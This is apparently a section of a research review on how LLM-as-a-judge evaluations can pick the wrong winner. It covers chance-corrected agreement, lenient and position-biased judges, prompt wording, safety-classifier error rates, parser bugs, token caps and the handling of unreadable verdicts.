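The headline result of the study is a gap of 33 to 41 percentage points between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench, which appears for every judge. Norman and colleagues attribute it to chance agreement. They assume a chance level of about one third, because a verdict can be A, B or a tie, and conclude that 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. The formula gives a different answer:

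κ = (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.78

With that chance level, a kappa of 0.48 would require raw agreement of only about 65%. The two figures probably cover different comparisons. The raw agreement leaves out every comparison that the human labelled a tie, while kappa appears to include them.

A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose humans call 23% of comparisons ties and split the rest evenly between A and B. Suppose also that a judge never calls a tie, picks A and B equally often, and agrees with humans on 85% of the comparisons where humans chose a winner.

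| Comparisons counted | Raw agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those with a human winner | 85% | 50% | 0.70 |
| All, including human ties | 65% | 38.5% | 0.44 |

Correcting for chance alone lowers the agreement figure by 15 points, from 85% to 0.70. Including ties lowers it by another 26, and the total drop of 41 points is within the published range. MT-Bench's human labellers also agreed with one another much less often when ties were included.

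RewardBench can serve as a check because every pair has a preferred answer. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with 94.4% of the benchmark's labels. Assuming 50% chance agreement, that gives a kappa of 0.888, close to the reported 0.886. The average gap across judges on RewardBench was only about 10 points.

The low kappas on MT-Bench reflect real disagreement, but much of it is probably about whether two answers are equally good. A team estimating how often a judge picks the wrong winner shouldn't take a kappa of 0.48 to mean that half of an 85% agreement rate is luck.

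### Judges that accept almost everything

Raw agreement can hide a serious bias when most outputs are good. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 language models to write feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts checked nearly 6,000 comments from six of the models and found about 7.5% invalid. Some of the invalid comments suggested a wrong fix, and others referred to code that wasn't in the student's program.

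Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. If a judge accepted exactly 96% of 925 valid comments and caught exactly 25% of 75 invalid ones, it would correctly accept 888 and correctly reject 19, but it would also accept 56 invalid comments. It would agree with the experts on about 907 of the 1,000 comments, or 91%, with a kappa of 0.24.

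Leniency like this also makes candidates look more alike. If a share *g* of a candidate's outputs is valid, the share a judge accepts is

accepted = *g* × (share of valid outputs accepted) + (1 − *g*) × (share of invalid outputs accepted)

The experts judged 95.4% of Claude Opus 3's comments valid, compared with 86.5% of GPT-4's. With the rates above, the judge would accept 95.0% of Opus's comments and 93.2% of GPT-4's, reducing Opus's lead from 8.9 points to 1.9. The judge would still rank the two models correctly if it treated them alike, but a small bias in GPT-4's favor could reverse the order.

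Gemini 2.5 Pro, the exception among the 14 judges, caught the most invalid comments (53.5%) but accepted the fewest valid ones (83.8%). Jain and colleagues measured correctness but not repeatability. Their study covers one task, and its newest judges date from 2025, so its rates may not hold for current models or other kinds of work.

### Reliable scores that don't follow human ones

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested seven judges with a method from educational testing. An exam analyst estimates a student's ability from answers to several questions. Choi and colleagues estimated the quality of each text or image from the scores a judge gave it under four versions of the same prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. Their model gives the probability that an item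 scores at least *k*:

P(score ≥ *k*) = logistic(α(θ − β_k))

Here θ is the item's underlying quality as the judge perceives it. The value β_k is the quality at which a score of *k* or more becomes as likely as not, and α measures how sharply that version of the prompt separates better items from worse ones. Reliability is then the share of variation in the estimates that comes from differences between items:

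reliability = variance of estimated θ / (variance of estimated θ + average uncertainty)

This formula does not use human scores or correct answers. The judges' reliability was most consistently high, at 0.80 to 0.96, when they scored AI-generated images, yet those scores had almost no correlation with human scores of the same images. For text, the correlations were about 0.2 to 0.5. The estimated quality of summaries rose with the human score, but for some image tasks the estimated quality levelled off or fell as the human score rose. Choi and colleagues suggest that the image judges may have responded to different aspects of quality than people did.

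Although the image scores were highly reliable, every image judge failed a separate test of how much trivial changes to the prompt's wording affected its scoring. The reliability coefficient also depends on the rating scale. GPT-4o's reliability in judging how natural a dialogue sounds rose from 0.57 to 0.95 when the researchers widened the scale from three points to five. The image judges used an eleven-point scale, which may explain part of their advantage in reliability over the text judges.

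A judge's correlation with human ratings can also be weak because of who did the rating. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge with two groups who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts' scores, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers' scores. Both groups' average ratings were reliable, so the near-zero correlation shows that the judge didn't measure what the crowdworkers measured. Whether this makes the judge wrong depends on whose standard the evaluation was meant to apply.

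### Error rates in safety tests

Judges in safety tests have a more consequential task, because they decide whether an attack has made a model produce harmful output. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) checked four such judges against human labels on 6,642 outputs from five kinds of attack on four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The judges were safety classifiers from earlier research, such as Llama Guard 3.

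On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, where guessing would be right half the time, three of the four judges had overall accuracies of 51%, 54% and 59%. Accuracy also varied with the model under attack. On plain harmful requests with no special attack technique, one judge was right 45% of the time for a small Llama model and 58% for a larger Gemma model. An uneven bias like this can distort a comparison of how safe two models are.

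A different pass mark would not have solved the problem. On outputs from the small Llama model, one judge scored a harmful output above a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time across attacks, where chance is 50%. This measure compares the scores directly, so it doesn't depend on the pass mark.

These error rates apply to a difficult sample. Another judge had already flagged all 6,642 outputs as harmful, and the human labellers agreed in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. The sample excludes the obvious refusals that make up most of an attack's results. A judge's accuracy over all outputs would be higher, but an attack's reported success rate counts the flagged outputs as successes, and almost four out of five of those in this sample were false alarms.

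## Can answer order, labels or instructions pick the winner?

Changing the order of two answers can reverse the result of a model comparison. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to judge its own answers to 80 questions against those of Vicuna-13B, a small open-weight model. Vicuna won 2 of the 80 comparisons when its answers came first and 66 when they came second. They also tested GPT-4 as the judge, and Alpaca-13B, a weaker model, as Vicuna's opponent.

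| Judge | Vicuna's opponent | Vicuna's wins when shown first | Vicuna's wins when shown second | Verdicts changed by swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 5.0% |

As judges, ChatGPT favoured the second answer and GPT-4 favoured the first, even though both were instructed not to let order affect their judgment. If a team had used ChatGPT as the judge and always shown Vicuna's answer second, Vicuna would have looked far better than ChatGPT, however often the team reran the evaluation.

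Both judges are obsolete, but order still affects some newer ones. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders and had to pick a winner. Picking at random would change half the verdicts when the order was swapped; the judges' actual rates ranged from 24% (GPT-OSS-120b) to 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1).

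The effect of answer order depends on the task as well as the judge. In tests by Norman and colleagues, swapping the order changed 5.2% of GPT-OSS-120b's verdicts on MT-Bench, where it could also declare a tie, and 11.5% on JudgeBench. A model's family and age are poor predictors of its position bias. Among the 21 judges tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest position bias and Gemini 2.5 Flash the second highest. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, had the fourth highest, though the researchers had turned off its reasoning.

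### How a fixed order creates a false winner

If a judge has no noise, the order of the answers decides the winner only when the quality gap between them is smaller than the judge's bias toward the answer shown first, as the earlier equation implies.

Suppose a judge compares models X and Y on 100 prompts and picks the first answer whenever the two are close. X is clearly better on 30 prompts, Y is clearly better on 40, and the other 30 are close. X wins 60 to 40 if its answer always comes first, but loses 70 to 30 if Y's always does. Putting X first can give it a false lead whenever the close prompts outnumber Y's lead on the clear ones, which is 10 here. Two models of similar strength tend to have many close prompts and a small lead between them, so their comparison is the easiest to reverse.

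The results from 2023 fit this account. Swapping the answers often changed GPT-4's verdict when its scores for them were within a point of each other on a ten-point scale, but its verdicts were fairly stable when the scores were at least three points apart. Order hardly affected its comparisons of Vicuna with the weaker Alpaca. A strong enough bias toward one position can still outweigh a clear difference in quality. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna's win rate against Alpaca was 90% in one order and 37.5% in the other.

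*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that random variation doesn't explain the position bias of capable judges, and that the quality gap between two answers strongly affects whether a verdict stays the same when the answers swap places. It also found that one judge can favour different positions on different tasks, so a team that finds a bias towards the first answer on one benchmark can't assume the same bias on the next.

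Answer order may have led to the wrong winner in at least one set of real verdicts. Liu and colleagues ranked six candidates from the verdicts of 20 judges on MT-Bench. Claude-v1 came first when their ranking model ignored answer order, but GPT-4 came first once they added a position effect for each judge. The adjusted ranking fully matched one based on 1,689 human votes. The adjustment also changes how much influence each judge has on the ranking, so claude-v1's position in the pairs may not be the only reason for the change in winner.

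### When the correct answer is always A

Answer order can also corrupt a test of the judges themselves, such as *RewardBench* (2024), which pairs chosen answers with rejected ones. Norman and colleagues describe a standard loader (the code that reads the dataset and fills in the judge prompt) that puts every chosen answer in position A and every rejected one in position B. The correct verdict on all 2,981 pairs is therefore A.

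This makes Cohen's kappa useless. Let *a* be the share of pairs on which the judge answers A. Since A is always correct, the observed agreement p_o is also *a*. The agreement expected by chance is

p_e = 1 × *a* + 0 × (1 − *a*) = *a*

because the correct label is A with probability 1 and B with probability 0. Kappa is then

κ = (*a* − *a*) / (1 − *a*) = 0

The result is the same whether the judge picks the right answer 60% or 99% of the time. At exactly 100%, the formula divides zero by zero. Under this loader, expected agreement in the formula rises until it equals observed agreement, although Norman and colleagues write that it "collapses".

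They had predicted that no judge would exceed a kappa of 0.05 on RewardBench. But when they shuffled the two answers separately for each pair, as the benchmark's official script does, the judges' kappas ranged from 0.616 to 0.898. The zeros had come from the loading code rather than from the judges or the dataset. Rerunning the judges could not have revealed this, because kappa is zero for any imperfect set of verdicts when the correct label never changes.

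A kappa of zero for every judge at least looks suspicious. Raw accuracy under the same loader looks normal, and it rewards judges for favouring the first position. Imagine two judges on this benchmark:

| Judge | How it decides | Accuracy, chosen answer always first | Accuracy, order shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | No position bias, right on 92% of pairs | 92% | 92% |
| Q | Right on the 80% of pairs with a clear difference, picks the first answer on the rest | 100% | about 90% |

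The faulty loader ranks Q above P, although P is the better judge. A judge that always answered A without reading anything would also score 100%. One with Q's ability but the opposite bias would score only 80%. On one dataset that Liu and colleagues analysed, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B picked the first answer in more than 99% of its judgments, even though it saw each pair in both orders. If it did the same on RewardBench, it would score about 99% with the faulty loader.

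### Letters, categories and scales

In most judge prompts, the first answer is labelled "A". Swapping the answers changes both their positions and their letters, so a swap can't show whether position or letter biases the verdict.

James Padolsey, an engineer at the Collective Intelligence Project, tried to separate the effects of order and labels by changing the labels. His *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* reports that eight models chose "Response B" over "Response A" about 61% of the time. Small changes in wording or labels, such as using "(A)" and "(B)" instead, could shift this preference by 5 to 10 percentage points or more. Labels with no natural order, such as "ID_123", reduced it by 4 to 7 points. Since 61% is 11 points above an even split, the letters may have caused about half of the preference.

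Padolsey also tried telling the models to avoid position bias. With the "(A)" and "(B)" labels, this instruction increased their preference for the second option by more than 5 points, and its effect differed with other labels. In one setup that had been more balanced without the instruction, the models chose A only 26.6% of the time with it. If every trial ended in a choice, B won 73.4%, which could be mistaken for a decisive victory by whichever candidate the script labelled B. The essay doesn't give the number of trials for this result and presents it as a notable case, so it shows that such an instruction can backfire but not how often. The experiments used models from around early 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7.

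When a judge grades one answer at a time, there is no answer order to affect the verdict, but the prompt still lists scores or categories in some order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) argues that choosing a score from a rubric resembles answering a multiple-choice question and is therefore subject to position bias. In Padolsey's classification tests, models changed their label for the same ambiguous item nearly every time the category order or the prompt template changed. The order of the criteria had a smaller effect. When the models rated an argument's clarity last instead of earlier, the average clarity score fell by about 3.5%.

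The format of the scale can matter much more. For one item, the average score for sexism was 1.68 on a scale from 1 to 5, but 3.17 on a scale from A to E where A meant highly sexist. Padolsey suggests that models associate high numbers with good quality, as in product reviews, and so are less likely to give a high number for a bad trait.

These effects can change the ranking even when every candidate is graded on the same scale. The order of the categories is most likely to change the grades of borderline answers, and one candidate may produce more of those than another.

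### Changing the judge's instructions

To see whether new instructions can change a result, a researcher has to compare their effect with that of an ordinary rerun. Yorke (2026) did this in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, using stored answers from GPT-4.1 mini and OpenAI's o3-mini to 500 Arena-Hard prompts. The judge was a pinned version of GPT-4.1 at temperature zero.

Yorke varied three parts of the instructions, making eight setups. The criteria were either Arena-Hard's usual ones or a set that put accuracy first. The judge either reasoned before its verdict or returned only the label. The prompt either described the task as coding assistance or left that description out. Yorke ran the default setup three times and each of the others twice, showing the judge every pair of answers in both orders. A score above 50 means GPT-4.1 mini came out ahead.

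| Setup | Average score | Outcomes changed by a rerun | Outcomes changed from the default | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 53.45 | 21.2% | – | 18.5% |
| Accuracy first | 52.96 | 19.3% | 26.9% | 21.1% |
| Label only | 49.36 | 5.6% | 41.6% | 43.5% |
| Accuracy first, label only | 49.48 | 2.0% | 46.6% | 52.7% |

The default setup's three runs scored 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50. About a fifth of the outcomes changed between runs, but the changes mostly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, for example, the verdict moved towards GPT-4.1 mini on 56 prompts and towards o3-mini on 49.

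The label-only setup lowered the score by 4.09 points (95% interval 2.47 to 5.68), so the drop is unlikely to be noise. When the judge reasoned first, all nine runs put GPT-4.1 mini ahead, with scores between 52.6 and 54.5. All eight label-only runs scored between 49.3 and 50.0, a tie or a very slight lead for o3-mini. A team using either setup would get consistent results, but the two setups would lead to different conclusions about which model is better.

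The main effect was a rise in ties. Compared with the default, 31.4% of prompts became ties, 6.2% stopped being ties and only 4.0% changed from a win for one model to a win for the other. The extra ties probably also made the label-only setups more repeatable, since a judge that calls half its comparisons ties has fewer close decisions to reverse. A team that chose its setup by repeatability alone would pick accuracy-first criteria with no reasoning, which produced ties on more than half the prompts.

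The missing reasoning may not be the only cause, because the label-only version also drops the default instructions for the judge to write its own answer first and to correct mistakes in the candidates' answers. In 2023, Wang and colleagues made a narrower change, asking for the explanation before the scores instead of after them. This raised ChatGPT's agreement with the majority view of three human labellers from 44.4% to 52.6%, and GPT-4's from 52.7% to 56.5%. The test used only 80 questions, and the labellers were three of the paper's authors.

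The accuracy-first criteria hardly moved Yorke's total, but they changed 26.9% of outcomes, 6.7 percentage points more than rerunning the two setups did on average. The coding description changed more outcomes than reruns did, by 5.5 points on mathematics prompts, where the description was false, and by 2.2 points on coding prompts, where the interval included zero.

Yorke had no gold labels for most prompts, so the study can't show which setup was right about the two models. In an earlier round of tests, one programming task could be checked by running the code. GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three examples in the task, but the default setup gave it a decisive win over a program that passed them all. With the accuracy-first criteria, the judge picked the working program. But it also did so in a later run of the default setup, so noise may have caused the error. Yorke also deliberately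 chose two models that score close to 50%. If two models are far apart, a four-point shift wouldn't change the winner.

### Saying the same thing in different words

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tried to change only the wording of the judge's prompt, whereas Yorke changed the judge's task. They used five versions of each prompt, and human reviewers checked that all five called for the same evaluation. When the researchers reran an unchanged prompt five times, the verdicts agreed with a kappa of 0.86. They then ranked four candidates with each version and compared the rankings.

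| Task | Comparisons between prompts in which first place changed | Average Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of answers (SQuAD v2) | 3 of 4 | 0.18 |
| Quality of summaries (SummEval) | 2 of 4 | 0.64 |
| Conversations with assigned personas | 2 of 4 | 0.80 |
| Conversations about set topics (Topical-Chat) | 1 of 4 | 0.83 |
| Everyday conversations (DailyDialog) | 0 of 4 | 1.00 |

On SQuAD v2, which has reference answers, GPT-4o ranked from first to third and Qwen3.6-Plus from first to fourth. Each ranking used only 100 samples, and when the researchers repeated a prompt unchanged, they measured whether the verdicts agreed, not whether the rankings did. Some changes in first place may therefore be noise between closely matched candidates.

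Human ratings gave little help in choosing among the prompt versions. On three datasets with such ratings, the original prompt's correlation with them was within 0.02 of the best version's. A team could therefore find that two wordings match human ratings equally well and still get a different winner from each.

Strong judges may be less sensitive to wording. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each varied by less than one point across three prompts in macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives each type of verdict equal weight. For a single judge in a single language, however, the best and worst prompts differed by 5.5 to 9.6 points on average. Even when two prompts produce equally accurate verdicts, the judge can make mistakes on different items, which could favour different candidates.

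A smaller experiment is harder to interpret because it lacks a comparison with reruns. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, ten questions under two prompt templates meant to be equivalent. Each judge compared the same two answers 20 times per template, and the majority verdict differed between templates for 5 of the 20 judge-question pairs. One template also asked for step-by-step evaluation, so more than the wording changed. Chance could also explain some of the differences, because a judge that prefers one answer 60% of the time will still give the other a majority in about one of every eight sets of 20 trials.

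### Picking a winner between near-equal answers

Asking a judge to pick a winner can exaggerate the difference between two answers. On each of 29 tasks, Yagubyan had the two judges compare a pair of answers 50 times and score each answer separately 50 times. The average gap between the separate scores was 0.19 points out of 10 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, and neither judge gave one set of answers significantly higher scores overall. Yet in direct comparisons the judges usually named a winner, and on about a third of the tasks they named the same one in all 50 trials.

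Yagubyan concludes that forced choice amplifies weak or nonexistent preferences, though the judges could call a tie, so the choice wasn't strictly forced. The conclusion fits the account of position bias above, because when two answers are nearly equal, a slight bias from order, a label or a phrase in the prompt is enough to decide between them. But the separate scores may also have missed real differences. They averaged about 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which left little room to reward a better answer, and a direct comparison can pick up a difference too small to change a score. The study had no gold labels to distinguish these explanations.

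Yagubyan also reports that GPT-4o-mini preferred answer A on 72% of the tasks and treats this as a bias towards the first position. The paper uses "A" both for the answer shown first and for the answer GPT-4o-mini wrote, and GPT-4o wrote the other. The judge may have favoured the position, its own writing or the better answer, and the 72% figure isn't enough to tell which.

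## Can parsing faults, cut-off answers or missing verdicts pick the winner?

Faults in the code around a judge can change the winner even if the judge's own comparisons are sound. A faulty parser will also produce the same wrong totals every time it reads the same stored outputs.

### A parser that read "incorrect" as "correct"

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, studied how often small models abandon a correct answer when a user objects. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and challenged its answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged each reply as CORRECT, INCORRECT, RETRACTED or UNCLEAR. The first judged run of their pilot produced 190 CORRECT verdicts, 10 RETRACTED and no INCORRECT or UNCLEAR. In that run, Qwen also scored 100% on the original questions.

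A model that small could not have scored 100%, and the researchers had already read transcripts in which it settled on a wrong answer. The parser was at fault. It worked roughly like this:

1. If the judge's text contains the letters CORRECT, record "correct".
2. Otherwise, if it contains INCORRECT, record "incorrect".
3. Otherwise, look for the remaining labels.

INCORRECT contains CORRECT, so step 1 matched every INCORRECT verdict and step 2 never had any effect. The repaired parser looks for INCORRECT first and matches only whole words, so a search for CORRECT no longer matches INCORRECT. The study's later figures for the 50-question pilot imply that Qwen had actually answered 24 questions correctly at first, or 48%.

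This fault can also reverse a ranking. Suppose X answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and the rest incorrectly. Y answers 80 correctly and 5 incorrectly, and the judge calls the other 15 unclear. The faulty parser gives X 100% and Y 85%, so X wins despite making ten times as many clear errors.

Other teams have written more careful parsers. The one in *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small models as judges, tries six patterns in order. It first looks for a verdict inside a box, and its last resort is to take whichever of "correct" and "incorrect" appears last in the text, without counting the "correct" inside "incorrect". Even this parser could misread a judge that ended with "I can't call this correct" and gave no clearer verdict. The parser in *PRIMEAPE* is stricter: it rejects conflicting verdicts and doesn't infer one from free text. A strict parser misreads fewer verdicts but leaves more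 of them missing, which can also affect the ranking.

### When a length limit cuts off the answer

Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or word fragments, and teams usually cap the number of tokens in an answer to control cost. A model that reaches the cap stops mid-sentence, so the judge receives an incomplete answer.

Suppose X and Y are equally good, but the cap cuts off X's answers on 12% of prompts, and X loses all of those comparisons. X's expected win rate is

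0.88 × 50% + 0.12 × 0% = 44%

On 500 prompts, the standard error is √(0.44 × 0.56 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points, so X's expected win rate of 44% is about 2.7 standard errors below 50%. Y's lead would probably be statistically significant. To tie, X would need to win 56.8% of the comparisons in which its answer was complete, because 0.88 × 56.8% is 50%. If X won 55% of those comparisons, it would be the better writer but would still lose overall, with 48.4%.

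Y is a false winner if only the test has the cap, because the loss then comes from the test's setup. If the finished product will have the same cap, an answer that doesn't fit is a real failure.

In Ayyagari's study of reruns, candidates could write at most 2,048 tokens per answer. By a conservative count, this cap cut off about 13% of the Arena-Hard answers. The first version of the paper gave the cap as 4,096 tokens, which was the judge's limit, so readers could not spot the problem from the published settings.

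Ayyagari warns that judges may treat incomplete answers differently, which could explain some of their disagreements on Arena-Hard. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, ranked itself above Qwen3-235B, and no other judge agreed. It may have favoured its own answers, or it may have penalised cut-off answers differently from the three Claude judges. Ayyagari didn't regenerate the answers with a higher length cap, so the study gives a reason to doubt parts of the ranking but doesn't show that the cap changed them. The overall cut-off rate of 13% doesn't settle this either, because it could mean that every candidate had 13% of its answers cut off, which might do little harm, or that half of the candidates had 26% cut off and the rest had none.

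Caps did much more damage in Garg and Sagtani (2026), *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*. Routing means sending each question to the cheapest model that can answer it, and the study compared four sizes of Google's Gemma 4. A cap of 256 tokens cut off 65% of answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and a cap of 512 cut off 57% on MedQA, a medical test. A model judge scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 and usually gave cut-off answers 0 or 1, often when the candidate had already identified the right choice.

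Garg and Sagtani also used a rule-based grader, which extracted the chosen letter and compared it with the answer key. The results on MMLU for the smallest and largest models were:

| Gemma 4 model | Full marks from the judge | Correct letter, where readable | No readable letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B (about 2 billion parameters) | 42.4% | 53.2% | 12.4% |
| 31B (31 billion) | 58.3% | 82.1% | 5.4% |

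The larger model led by 28.9 points under the answer key but by only 15.9 under the judge. Truncation is just one possible cause of this difference, since the judge also rewarded well-presented reasoning. Far more answers were cut off than lacked a letter the rule-based grader could read, so most of the cut-off answers must have contained one.

The four Gemma models stayed in the same order under both methods. But the judge gave full marks to Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta, on 65.5% of the MMLU questions, which put it ahead of Gemma 4 31B. That ranking may be wrong, since Gemma 4 31B picked the right letter 82.1% of the time. Garg and Sagtani report only judge scores for Llama, so their data can't confirm this.

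A cap on answer length is most likely to change a ranking when some candidates write more than others. On two sets of coding tasks, Gemma 4 E2B wrote 50% and 65% more tokens than the 31B model. If it also wrote more on the knowledge tests, as Garg and Sagtani suppose, the caps there would have hurt E2B, the smallest model, most.

### When the judge runs out of room

Judges have length limits too. If a judge explains its reasoning before giving a verdict, the verdict is the first part cut off when the output is too long. *SLMJury* tests judges with limits of 10 tokens, enough for a one-word verdict, and 8,192 tokens, enough for extended reasoning.

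In Ayyagari's 80-prompt pilot, the two judges wrote their verdicts as ordinary text, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. About 24% of the outputs from Gemini 2.5 Pro had no readable verdict, compared with almost none from Claude Haiku 4.5. Because an explanation for this task normally takes a few hundred tokens, Ayyagari concludes that Gemini got stuck repeating itself, a known problem at temperature zero. The pilot gave Gemini the smallest reasoning allowance available, so the 24% figure doesn't apply to its default settings.

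These failures must have been concentrated in a minority of prompts, because most prompts kept at least nine of their ten verdicts. One prompt had no readable verdict in ten runs. If each output had an independent 24% chance of failing, the chance of this happening to at least one of 80 prompts would be about 1 in 20,000. When the two answers were swapped, every prompt produced at least one readable verdict, so the order of the answers may affect whether a verdict goes missing.

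For the main study, Ayyagari switched to *structured output*, in which the provider's software forces the judge to fill in set fields. The judge still wrote an explanation first, then had to enter A, B or "tie" in a separate field. Failures fell from about 24% to almost zero, and at least 99.8% of verdicts were valid for every judge and benchmark. This may not always work as well, because a judge that repeats itself in the explanation field can still hit the length limit. Ayyagari also cites evidence that a forced format can change how a model reasons.

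### Three ways to count an unreadable verdict

If verdicts go missing more often for one candidate than for another, the rule for counting them can decide the ranking. Suppose a judge compares each of three candidates with the same reference model on 100 prompts:

| Candidate | Wins | Losses | Unreadable | Win rate, unreadable = loss | Win rate, unreadable = tie | Win rate, unreadable left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
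| X | 60 | 40 | 0 | **60%** | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 56 | 34 | 10 | 56% | **61%** | 62.2% |
| Z | 44 | 26 | 30 | 44% | 59% | **62.9%** |

X wins if unreadable verdicts count as losses, Y wins if they count as ties, and Z wins if the team leaves them out. Each rule would give the same winner on every recount. The team can't tell from these data which candidate is best, because Y's win rate could be from 56% to 66% and Z's from 44% to 74%, depending on what the unreadable verdicts would have been.

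Published studies handle unreadable verdicts differently. *LaoBench* (2025), a test of models in the Lao language, retries once and then records a tie "to avoid introducing systematic bias". But recording ties also introduces bias, because it pulls every win rate towards 50%. A candidate that wins 70% of its readable comparisons but has 20% unreadable would score 66%, and one that wins 30% with the same share unreadable would score 34%.

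Yorke treated unreadable verdicts as missing and dropped a prompt if the verdict in either answer order was unreadable. This keeps the two orders balanced but loses data quickly. If 24% of verdicts failed at random, it would discard 42% of prompts. Yorke also retried some unreadable verdicts from the Claude and Gemini judges but none from GPT-4.1, the main judge.

Leaving items out is safe only if the missing ones resemble the rest. For example, if a judge often returns no verdict on difficult prompts, a candidate with many missing verdicts will be scored on easier prompts. In the Garg and Sagtani study, the rule-based grader left out answers without a readable letter, which were most common for the smallest model. Counting them as wrong would lower that model's MMLU score from 53.2% to 46.6% and the largest model's from 82.1% to 77.7%, widening the gap by about two points.

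A judge may also refuse to answer, which calls for a separate rule. *JudgeSense* (2026) measures whether a judge gives the same verdict when the prompt's wording changes. It counts an unreadable output as a disagreement but removes refusals. If a refusal counted as a verdict, a judge that refused everything would appear perfectly consistent. Removing refusals leaves judges scored on different items, so *JudgeSense* repeats the comparison on only the items every judge answered.

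Failure rates can also vary by language. *PRIMEAPE* reports the share of valid verdicts averaged over languages, an average that can hide a serious problem in one of them. If 99% of a judge's verdicts were readable in each of nine languages but only 60% in a tenth, the average would still be 95.1%. A ranking in the tenth language would depend heavily on the rule for missing verdicts. The *PRIMEAPE* parser accepts labels in the local language as well as in English, which removes one likely cause of such failures.

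Readable verdicts can vary in quality between languages too. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (Katzy, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on code comments in Dutch, English, Greek, Polish and Chinese. The judges were unstable across languages and missed important language errors, so a pipeline that works in English needs separate checks in other languages.

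### A judge that matched short answers more easily

A model judge can also make errors when it has to match a free-form answer to a fixed label. *Beyond Accuracy* (Noe, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared four GPT-4o-based systems that interpreted UK traffic signs. A judge scored each description from 0 to 10 and gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether the system had identified the sign.

A version that reasoned step by step came first by score but third by yes-or-no verdict, while the plain version came third by score and first by verdict. In 4.8% of evaluations, the judge gave a description at least 7 out of 10 but decided that it had not identified the sign. These cases were concentrated in the two systems with longer outputs. Noe and colleagues concluded that the judge could match short descriptions to the sign labels more easily.

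They then required every system to end with a line naming one of 25 sign categories, and replaced the judge's yes-or-no verdict with a text search. At least 99.5% of outputs followed the format. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from the pattern of disagreements and from a ranking they considered unlikely. A direct test would have varied the length of a description without changing the sign it identified.

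### Parsing faults in rule-based graders

Much of the evidence on parsing comes from rule-based graders, which use code instead of a judge to read the candidates' answers. The way a candidate writes its answers therefore directly affects its score. With a model judge, the parser reads only the judge's text, so a parsing fault favours one candidate only if the judge's verdicts or output format differ between candidates.

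Aamir and Bin Adil measured one such fault by comparing their judge with a grader that accepted any reply containing the right answer. If the answer was Mars and the model gave in by writing "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus", the grader marked the reply as correct. As a result, the grader underestimated the rate at which models gave in by about 18 percentage points for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 24 for Llama 3.2 1B. A comparison of the two models would therefore be off by about six points.

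*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) examined rule-based grading of 36 models on 15 tasks. The grader looked for a closing line that began with "Final answer:". The researchers checked its results against labels from a language model, which agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time.

On open-ended mathematics, Llama 3 70B broke the required format in more than 60% of its answers. The grader understated its accuracy by 30.4 points, 29 of them because of parsing failures, and the model fell an average of 13 places in the ranking. On multiple-choice tasks, the accuracy the grader measured for Gemma 3 27B was only 0.1 points off, but Gemma rose almost five places because the grader marked other models too low.

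A low rate of parsing failures doesn't guarantee a fair ranking. Qwen 3 32B fell about 18 places on multiple-choice tasks, but parsing failures accounted for only 0.5 of the 23.8 points it lost. The grader usually extracted Qwen's answer and then failed to match it with the key.

Dwivedi and Soni (2026) found in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* that replacing a parser could change which model came first. Five models sorted 200 news articles into four categories, with different numbers of worked examples in the prompt. The scores below are macro-F1.

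| Model | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, original parser | 0.796 | 0.256 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, new parser | 0.907 | 0.785 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.898 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.746 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.891 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.835 |

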